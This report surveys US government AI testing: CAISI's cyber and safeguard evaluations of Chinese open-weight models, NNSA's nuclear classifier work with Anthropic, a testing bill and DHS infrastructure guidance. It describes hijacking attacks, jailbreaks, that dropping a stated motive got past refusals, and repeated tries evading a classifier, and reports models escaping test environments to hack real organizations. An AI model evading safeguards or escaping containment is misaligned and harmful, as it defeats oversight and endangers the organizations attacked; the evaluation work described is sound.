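To compare costs, CAISI looked for an American model similar to V4 Pro in ability and price, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI included this among its key findings even though it was unwelcome to an administration that wants to promote American AI, which is some evidence that political pressure had not decided the results.

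### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight (downloadable) model at the time. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

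The results for GLM-5.2 cover four domains and leave out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had been far behind. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 Pro 44%, a difference well within the margin of error. These results are not enough to conclude that China had closed two of the eight months in a few weeks.

The evidence for a narrowing gap is better in cyber. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

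GLM-5.2 still scored well below the strongest American models on ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The test gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets toward turning each one into a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

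CAISI's security findings on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 were better than its findings from the year before. The center tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, delivered by email, calendar event or document, and none succeeded. It then used a program that continually invents and refines attacks. GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The first result alone would have been misleading, because a developer can train a model to resist public attacks.

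The safeguard tests had a similar weakness. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 known jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a harmful purpose, so an attacker only has to leave out the motive. Defenders make the same requests to test their own software, and refusals would hinder that work.

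GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the results provide little evidence about uplift.

These safeguards matter less for a model that people can download. A user who runs GLM-5.2 privately can alter its weights to remove most refusals, and CAISI warns that its results show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts.

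Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Developers' own scores deserve some caution, since Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI later published on GLM-5.3 too.

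Z.ai's delay shows that a developer can make time for testing without a government order. That time is limited for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the files once thousands of people have downloaded them. A company that discovers a problem in a closed model can still change it or switch it off.

### The 2026 joint test with the UK institute

CAISI and its British partner, now called the AI Security Institute, worked much faster on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their first results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so people could read a government assessment before deciding whether to use the downloadable model.

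The speed of the testing limited its scope. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only a selection of cyber evaluations, and they estimated the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on that benchmark, against 24% for GLM-5.2. A week earlier, CAISI had published a score of 21% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, so differences of a few points between reports may come from the test set-up. More importantly, Kimi K3 achieved a complete attack, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine, for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. With only 41 flaws tested, Kimi K3's true success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as about 7%.

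The second test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take it over, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Attempts that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

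The single success shows that a downloadable model can carry out the whole attack without human help, but it is a poor guide to how often this would happen, since one success in ten tries is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Real networks are also harder to attack. The simulated one had no defenders, security software or penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure that the attack could be completed.

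UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. They could not make Moonshot change the model, and since the company is Chinese, neither could Congress. The practical value of evaluating foreign open-weight models is that it helps defenders judge how soon criminals will have similar tools.

### What the public learns about each country's models

Every model evaluation that NIST lists among the center's publications since the renaming is of a Chinese model. The nearest equivalent for American companies is the 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic, which examined specific flaws rather than assessing a model overall.

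This doesn't mean that the center tests Chinese models more. It has done more than 40 evaluations, many times the number it has published, and its agreements with American developers are for tests before release, whose results the public doesn't see. The reports on Chinese models include American models for comparison, and readers can learn a good deal from them. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, gives Mythos Preview's scores on nine benchmarks, but it doesn't discuss whether Anthropic had adequate safeguards or what the center told the company.

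One reason for the difference is that CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone, and owes the developer no confidentiality. American companies give the center access to unreleased products voluntarily, and would be less willing to do so if they expected embarrassing headlines. Another reason is security, because a detailed report on an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Both reasons justify some secrecy before release. They are less convincing after release, once the flaws are fixed, and AISI was able to publish two reports in 2024 under the same kind of agreement.

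The center's instructions help explain why it has published detailed findings on Chinese models, which many Americans will never use, but very few on the American models they use every day. Its 2025 mission emphasizes adversaries' AI, and the AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate". Neither calls for similar public reports on American models.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer.

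### Did the White House stop the center from publishing?

In June 2026 several outlets and politicians said that the Trump administration had stopped the center from publishing its evaluations. The claim comes from a single Wall Street Journal article of 9 June by Amrith Ramkumar, who relied on unnamed sources. Budd (2026) cites the article in a letter to the White House. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to "pause" public reports while the administration carried out the president's new order on AI and cybersecurity. CAISI would continue to test models and share the results within the government.

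A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The order set up classified testing of models' cyber abilities, with a leading role for the National Security Agency, so a dispute over who should report on such tests is plausible.

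Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June. He praised the center's work on DeepSeek and asked the administration to let it publish "to the extent possible" (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He cited "reports" that the center had received the instruction, and he did not claim to know of it independently. Later references to a ban mostly repeat the same story, so they add little evidence.

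The center's later publications show that any general halt was short. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's article, and the Kimi K3 results six days later. The publication on GLM-5.3 followed. The GLM-5.2 cover is dated 8 July, so the report may have waited nine days for approval, though ordinary editing could also take that long.

This is consistent with the Journal's account of a pause but doesn't prove there was one, because the center had gone longer between evaluations before. It does show that the center didn't permanently lose the ability to publish. A narrower restriction on reports about American models could still be in force, but it would be hard to detect because the center had published no such reports for a year and a half before the alleged instruction.

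Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, raised a different complaint in August. Khanna (2026) wrote that the center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had asked for them. The center's reports support this, since the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation had a section on censorship and those on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have none. But the June instruction cannot be the original cause, because the V4 Pro evaluation came out on 1 May, more than a month before the Journal's story. The center may have decided that cyber risks were more urgent, or someone may have told it to drop the subject.

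Khanna also asked why the center had lost two directors since April. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and Chris Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director then took charge temporarily. The center depends on the administration for its leadership, so it is not well placed to resist an instruction about what to publish, whether or not it received one in June.

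### Testing what the government buys

CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration may give the center influence that does not depend on publication. Under the agreement, the center helps evaluate AI for USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and use commercial models. NIST describes the agreement as a memorandum of understanding, so it is a commitment between two agencies and places no duty on developers.

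The center's tests could still affect developers through federal purchasing. If the purchasing agency accepted only models that resist a certain share of hijacking attempts, a developer whose model failed could sell it to everyone else but would lose federal customers until the model improved. The center already has suitable tests.

NIST has not announced a pass mark, so the center's results are only advice to the buyer. Even a strict pass mark would apply only to the version that a company sells to the government, not to the public version or to a Chinese model downloaded at home.

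## Nuclear and weapons testing at the Department of Energy

NIST's center tests whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It leaves tests for nuclear weapons risks to the Department of Energy, because the law on nuclear secrets prevents almost anyone else from doing them properly. The department's weapons agency, NNSA, has helped one company build a working safeguard. Much of the department's other work on AI risk is classified, and its most visible AI projects since late 2025 have been about using AI.

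### Why companies cannot write the nuclear test

A company's staff cannot ordinarily grade a model's answers on nuclear weapon design, because the correct answers are often Restricted Data and the staff lack clearances. The company can lawfully write questions from textbooks and declassified histories, but a high score on those would only show that the model had learned publicly available information. The worrying case is a model that derives classified information from public physics, which the company would have trouble distinguishing from a confident mistake.

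If a company sends its model's answers to the government for grading, the grades can still reveal secrets. Suppose a model suggests five possible dimensions for a weapon part, and a government scientist tells the company that the third is right. The scientist has disclosed Restricted Data, even though the model produced the number. The government therefore has to run the test on secure computers and decide how much of the result to share with the company.

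Nuclear secrecy law also offers a possible way to stop the release of an AI model. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Attorney General ask a judge to forbid a disclosure of Restricted Data. The Department of Energy could supply the evidence in such a case, but only a judge could issue the order. In 1979 a federal judge used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case a few months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. It is unclear whether a judge would treat a model's weights like a magazine article.

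### The October 2024 memorandum

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (Executive Office of the President, 2024), issued on 24 October, divided the testing of frontier models among federal agencies. NIST's center would lead voluntary, unclassified tests and act as the government's main contact with developers. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of cyber abilities, and the Department of Energy would lead tests for nuclear risk.

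Biden told NNSA to work toward "rapid systematic testing" of models for nuclear and radiological risks. (A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) NNSA needed computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data and classified threat intelligence. It also needed regularly updated automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and the technical and legal means to move a company's model onto government computers quickly and securely. NIST's center can test American models through cloud services, but a nuclear tester often can't, because both the questions and the answers may be classified.

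NNSA was to test each model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might improve its performance. A model that refuses to answer, or answers badly, might do much better after further training on technical material. A foreign government with a stolen copy could give it that training.

| Deadline | Task for the Department of Energy |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Seek to build the nuclear and radiological testing system, through NNSA |
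| 22 April 2025 | Use it to complete first evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving the model |
| 22 May 2025 | Agree a plan for classified chemical and biological evaluations with Homeland Security and NIST's center |
| 21 July 2025 | Send the president the first yearly report on nuclear evaluations, and start a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |

All these deadlines fell after Biden left office. The memorandum carried out an instruction in Executive Order 14110, so it came within the review of earlier AI policies that President Trump ordered in January 2025. NNSA also had only to "seek to develop" a testing system, while the National Security Agency had to "develop" one.

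The yearly report had to summarize each evaluation, assess whether the testing methods were good enough, and recommend any corrective action, including steps to keep Restricted Data from leaking. Biden did not require the department to publish any of the report, but the department had to share its results with NIST's center within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

The Department of Energy also belongs to the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, the interagency group that NIST's center chairs. The taskforce is useful because the same model may be able to help with a cyberattack on a reactor and with the design of a weapon, and no single agency has the experts to test for both. It has no authority over developers, and public accounts describe its members and purpose but not its findings.

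### From red-teaming to a classifier

In April 2024, six months before the memorandum, NNSA experts began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it for purposes such as developing weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither side disclosed what the testers found.

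After a year of this work, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a defense. NNSA listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's staff. This avoided the marking problem, since Anthropic could learn what to look for without learning the secrets behind the signs.

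Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. NNSA could not share classified material to test it, and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate synthetic ones, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the test.

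The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

### What zero false alarms means

Anthropic did not publish the number of harmless prompts, but its percentages are enough to estimate it. Because there were no false alarms, every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so harmful prompts made up

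3.8/5.2 ≈ 73%

of the test. Of 300 prompts, that is about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones.

Eighty harmless conversations are a small sample for concluding that false alarms are rare. If the classifier wrongly flags a share p of harmless conversations, the chance that it flags none of 80 is (1 − p)^80, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%. At the 95% confidence level, the true false alarm rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 3.7%.

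Suppose Anthropic runs the classifier on a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, along with 100 real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier should catch about 95 of the real attempts. The number of false alarms depends on a rate that the test barely narrows down:

| True false alarm rate | False alarms | Real attempts caught | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
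| 3.7% | 37,000 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

All three false-alarm rates are consistent with the test result. At the first rate, staff would read nearly 400 flagged conversations for each real one. At the last, about half of the alerts would be real. To show that the rate was below 0.01%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

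The overall accuracy of 96%, which much of the coverage reported, is even less informative because it depends on the mix of prompts. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. In the example, a program that never flagged anything would be useless but still 99.99% accurate.

The detection rate is based on more data, about 220 harmful prompts, so its margin of error is about ±3 percentage points. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 5.2% chance of getting past the classifier, 13 tries would give an even chance of at least one success. The classifier would probably have flagged the other 12 attempts, so the company would have plenty of warning if someone acted on the flags.

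These margins are also valid only if the test prompts were a fair sample and Anthropic had not used them to improve the classifier. Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). If the two sets overlapped or were very similar, the classifier would do worse on new conversations than the percentages suggest.

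### What happened in use

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier as an experiment on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic. It soon raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging some conversations in which people were only discussing current events.

The test on 80 harmless prompts had not revealed this problem. False alarms from a news story also come in bursts, because thousands of people ask about the same thing in the same week. A classifier with a low average false-alarm rate can therefore still overwhelm the staff during a crisis, when real attempts are also more likely.

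Anthropic dealt with the problem by adding a second system that reviews and summarizes groups of flagged conversations together. With this extra context, it correctly identified the discussions of current events as harmless. The design is sensible because the second review, which is more careful and takes more compute, only has to handle what the classifier flags. But it can't catch a harmful conversation that the classifier missed.

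The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red-teamers did not write their prompts to test the classifier. However, they deliberately used alarming requests, which may have been easier to spot than a careful attacker's. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice but did not publish the number of alerts or the share that were real.

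Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that those developers could easily adopt it. That is plausible for companies that run their models on their own servers. But a classifier offers little protection for an open-weight model, because users can run the model without it.

### Is there anything to protect?

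Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as "security theater". Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety, and her institute is often critical of the AI industry. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

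Khlaaf is right that catching alarming questions isn't enough to show that a company's safeguard is valuable. The company would also have to show that the model's answers could help someone build a bomb. A bomb maker would also need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply.

Her argument is weaker if a model can work out things that weren't in its training data. Much of the physics behind Restricted Data is public, so a model might derive a secret by combining scattered public facts or doing a difficult calculation correctly. This becomes more likely as models improve. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes better mathematical and scientific reasoning than in earlier models. The classifier may also be useful even if the model has no dangerous knowledge, because persistent attempts to get weapons advice are worth noticing.

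NNSA is well placed to say whether Claude produced accurate weapon information, because its experts had direct access to the model for a year and knew the right answers. But confirming that it did would show people where to find that information. Denying it would be safer, though if NNSA issued denials only for safe models, its silence about another model would suggest that model was unsafe. The public is therefore unlikely to get a clear answer either way.

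Companies' own safety reports don't fill the gap. Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long but has less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks. The September document has long chapters on biology and cyberattacks, but its table of contents lists no nuclear section. NNSA may well have tested the newer models anyway, but a customer or a member of Congress could not tell from the table of contents.

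### Testbeds, chemistry and biology

Even less is public about the department's other tests, including those on its AI testbeds. In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a plan to study how well GPT-4o could help people with ordinary biology procedures, such as growing cells. The planned study was close to an uplift study, and used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones.

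Under the October 2024 memorandum, the department's pilot project would provide the experts, equipment and buildings for classified chemical and biological tests. Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help interpret the results. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development". The safeguards matter because the United States has promised in treaties not to develop chemical or biological weapons, and a secret government laboratory that checks whether an AI model's recipe for a pathogen works could look to another country like a weapons program.

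NIST's center has been more visible than the department in this area. The table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 report lists red-teaming with the center among the biological tests and does not mention the department. The department's laboratories may have taken part through the TRAINS taskforce, but outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed.

The lack of information matters more for biology than for nuclear weapons. A biological weapon doesn't require anything as hard to obtain as plutonium, so a lack of knowledge and skill is a bigger obstacle for an attacker. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Both conclusions were based largely on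 Anthropic's own tests. The department's secure laboratories would be useful for checking them if the department had a working program for such tests and Anthropic agreed to take part.

### From assessing AI to using it

Since November 2025 the department has also led the Genesis Mission, President Trump's national effort to use AI in science, which NNSA has joined. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that it designed with AI and supercomputers and partly 3D-printed. The agency said these methods had sharply reduced the cost and the time between design and flight. NIST (2026) joined the mission in August through its AI centers for manufacturing and critical infrastructure.

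The department was already a customer of Anthropic, whose models it was testing. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 staff, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). When Anthropic announced a Genesis Mission partnership, it listed both the Livermore project and the nuclear classifier as past work with the department and said it hoped to expand the relationship.

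This arrangement has advantages. Scientists who use a model every day learn its weaknesses, and a department that plans to put one on classified networks has a strong reason to test it well. But a customer mainly needs to know whether a model is reliable when its own cleared staff use it. Whether the model would help an outsider build a weapon is a separate question, and people can become less eager to investigate it once they are satisfied that the model is reliable.

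The relationship with Anthropic also depended on politics. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026) that the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of Anthropic technology.

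It is not clear whether the review interrupted the nuclear tests. Testing a model for danger is different from using it for government work, but a broad order to stop may cover both. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the government's help, but it could not replace the cleared experts who would notice when a new model needed a new list of warning signs. By June the White House had led a thaw in relations, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), though a new dispute had also taken some of the company's models offline.

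That month Trump also signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI for national security, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes. Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. He told the Secretary of Energy, along with defense and intelligence leaders, to help companies improve the security of data centers and advanced AI. This help may include joint testing and research.

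Memorandum 11 therefore still allows the department to do some assessment of AI, but the emphasis has shifted from Biden's 2024 aim of having NNSA find out how a model could help someone build a weapon to Trump's 2026 aim of having the department use American AI and help protect it from theft and attack. Better security at data centers reduces the nuclear risk slightly, because a stolen model can be run without a classifier to monitor its use, but it doesn't replace testing the model. The Congressional Research Service also doesn't list the department among the agencies responsible for the classified cyber tests that Trump ordered three days before he signed the memorandum.

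### The bill to make testing compulsory

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want to give the department a much larger role. They introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September. They argued in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that the risks of AI "continue to grow unchecked and underreported". FedScoop contrasted their proposal with Trump's move away from his predecessor's safety policies.

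The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Biden used for reporting. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use would count as a developer from the first steps toward a training run. A company that heavily adapts a large open-weight model could therefore be covered even if its own training took little computing power.

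Developers would have to take part in a testing program at the department and, on request, hand over their system's code, training data and weights, along with details of how they built it. A developer that did not comply could not sell the system, release it or give outsiders access to it. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no upper limit.

The department would have 90 days to set up the program. It would run classified tests, including red-teaming at the level of a sophisticated attacker, and give each developer a formal report. Within 360 days the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, possibly including nationalization. The program would end after seven years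 unless Congress renewed it.

The bill would require companies to let the government examine their models, which no agency can require now, but it would set no passing score. A developer that handed over everything and received a terrible report would have met its obligations and could release the model the next day.

The department might still be able to delay a release. The bill does not define what it means to "participate" or limit how long a test may take, so a secretary could argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are complete. The developers' duties also have no separate starting date, while the department has 90 days to create the program. Read literally, the bill could block every new release until the program exists. A deadline like the 30 days in Biden's memorandum would fix the first problem, and a later starting date for the developers' duties would fix the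 second.

The definitions are very broad. The department would have to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include losses of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labor market. "Loss-of-control scenarios" include any in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, such as a chatbot replying in English after a user has asked for French.

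The computing threshold, by contrast, is too rigid. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution of Congress became law. Biden had let Commerce update its threshold as training became more efficient. Under the bill, the Energy Department might need a new law for each update.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a blog about security regulation, notes that the bill provides no new funding. It also argues that a duty to supply information, backed by a penalty, makes the program a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. That growth is not certain, since Congress would have to pass another law. But the bill directs the secretary to recommend licensing requirements, so its sponsors plainly have regulation in mind.

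The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, shows no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

### Is this the right department?

There is no serious alternative to NNSA for testing AI models on nuclear risks. It knows the right answers and has the cleared experts and secure buildings, and its work with Anthropic shows that it can turn secret knowledge into something a private company can use. Its laboratories also have long experience protecting information that foreign spies want. That experience would matter if developers had to hand over their model weights, because the world's best models, collected in one place, would be an extremely attractive target. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar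 concern about the sensitive model data that the government may gather under the 2026 cyber order.

The department's computers let it run and modify a model without relying on the developer, which is valuable for classified tests. But they are only a limited argument for giving it a testing role. NNSA's first tests of Claude used Anthropic's existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business. For many tests, the scarce resource is people with both a clearance and AI experience, and the department competes for them with companies that pay much more.

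The main argument against the department is that it would judge a technology it also promotes. The Atomic Energy Commission likewise both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it after years of complaints that the two jobs conflicted. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while research and weapons work went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The department therefore descends from the part of the commission that Congress did not trust to regulate, and under the Genesis Mission it is again promoting a technology, this time AI.

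The conflict of interest is smaller for weapons tests, because no official at NNSA benefits from letting terrorists learn how to build a bomb and the agency's reputation depends on preventing it. The conflict would be larger for the bill's other subjects, such as whether AI products damage competition or put people out of work. The department needs AI companies for its flagship science program, which gives it some reason to go easy on them.

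It also has little experience with those questions, or with consumer software. This mattered little for the nuclear classifier, because Anthropic knew how people use chatbots and NNSA only had to know about weapons, though neither anticipated how a week of Middle East news would affect the results. Testing for harm to civil liberties or the labor market would depend far more on knowing how people use AI systems, and access to classified information would help little.

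A narrower bill would suit the department better. Congress could require developers to submit their most capable models for nuclear, chemical and biological tests, set the department a deadline, and fund the work. It could let an agency that isn't also a customer of the developers decide what to do about a bad result.

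## Homeland Security and critical infrastructure

While the Department of Energy's experts try to find out what an AI model could help an attacker do, the Department of Homeland Security works mostly with the likely victims, such as power companies, water utilities, hospitals and banks. Few of these operators have to follow its advice on AI, and the smallest often lack the staff to do so.

### Three kinds of risk

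In December 2023 CISA sorted AI's risks to infrastructure into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or use AI. The categories appear in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

In an attack using AI, a criminal posing as a supplier might use a language model to write a convincing email that gets an engineer at a water utility to give away a password. In an attack on AI, an intruder might feed false meter readings to a power company's demand forecasting system, causing the company to schedule too little generation. AI can also fail without an attack. For example, a water utility's system that learned to dose chlorine from data collected in ordinary weather might choose a badly wrong dose after a flood.

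In August 2026, CISA and the FBI warned that hackers were using AI in a campaign against Siemens S7 controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. According to Jones (2026), in *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn*, the hackers were developing scripts disguised as legitimate software, and their targets included the energy and water industries.

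The categories fit other events of that summer less well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). If such a model broke into a utility, the utility would suffer an attack that no human had planned, caused by a failure at a company it might never have dealt with.

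### The April 2024 guidelines and the weapons report

Homeland Security published its safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators on 29 April 2024. The 28-page document, summarized in SC Media's *Defending infrastructure, securing systems key to CISA’s new AI guidelines*, covers the same three categories. Its advice follows the four functions of NIST's risk framework: govern, map, measure and manage.

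CISA based the guidelines partly on reports from the federal agencies that oversee each infrastructure sector. The agencies had found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, mostly in work that was already partly automated. But the reports contained very little about how likely each risk was, so CISA could list dangers in the guidelines but not rank them for operators. A large power company can have its security team do that ranking, but a small town's water system may not have a security team.

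The department finished its report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the same time but did not release it until June. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the report is mainly about chemical and biological threats, and its recommendations build on promises AI companies had already made. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office that wrote the report, told GZERO in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI would "lower barriers to entry for all actors".

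The report's most useful findings concern weaknesses outside the AI models. Existing rules on biological and chemical security had gaps that AI could make more dangerous. An attacker still needed a laboratory, which was a serious obstacle, but Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) notes the report's warning about cloud labs, automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. Someone could use them to develop parts of a weapon without owning any equipment. Rules on whom cloud labs may serve would help whichever model an attacker used, including one downloaded from abroad.

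### The advisory board and its framework

Homeland Security also set up the 22-member AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. Nearly half of the members led technology companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and More Join DHS AI Safety Board* lists other members from Delta Air Lines, Northrop Grumman, Occidental Petroleum, civil rights groups and Stanford University, along with the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle.

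Critics objected that the companies selling AI would be advising the government on the dangers of their own products. Others wanted more members from open-source AI. Meta, the best-known American developer of open-weight models at the time, had no seat because Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas had excluded social media companies.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the board could only give advice, and good advice required people who knew how the systems worked. A bigger problem was that the board had an airline and an oil company but nobody from a water utility, a hospital or a community bank, the kinds of operator that would find its advice hardest to follow.

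The board's main product was the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* of November 2024. It divides duties among five groups, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) and Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure*:

| Group | Main duties |
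|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers, control access, protect data centers, watch for suspicious activity |
| AI developers | Design for security, test for dangerous capabilities, get independent assessments of riskier models |
| Infrastructure owners and operators | Maintain cybersecurity, protect customer data, be open about how they use AI, monitor its performance |
| Civil society, including universities | Do research on testing, help develop standards |
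| Government | Advance standards, support research, use AI responsibly |

This division helps because each group sees a different part of a problem. If an intruder corrupted the power company's demand forecasts, the cloud provider might notice a strange login, the power company would notice that the forecasts were wrong, and the developer would know how to retrain the forecasting model. But all the duties are voluntary. If the developer decided that retraining was too expensive, the power company's only recourse would be its contract.

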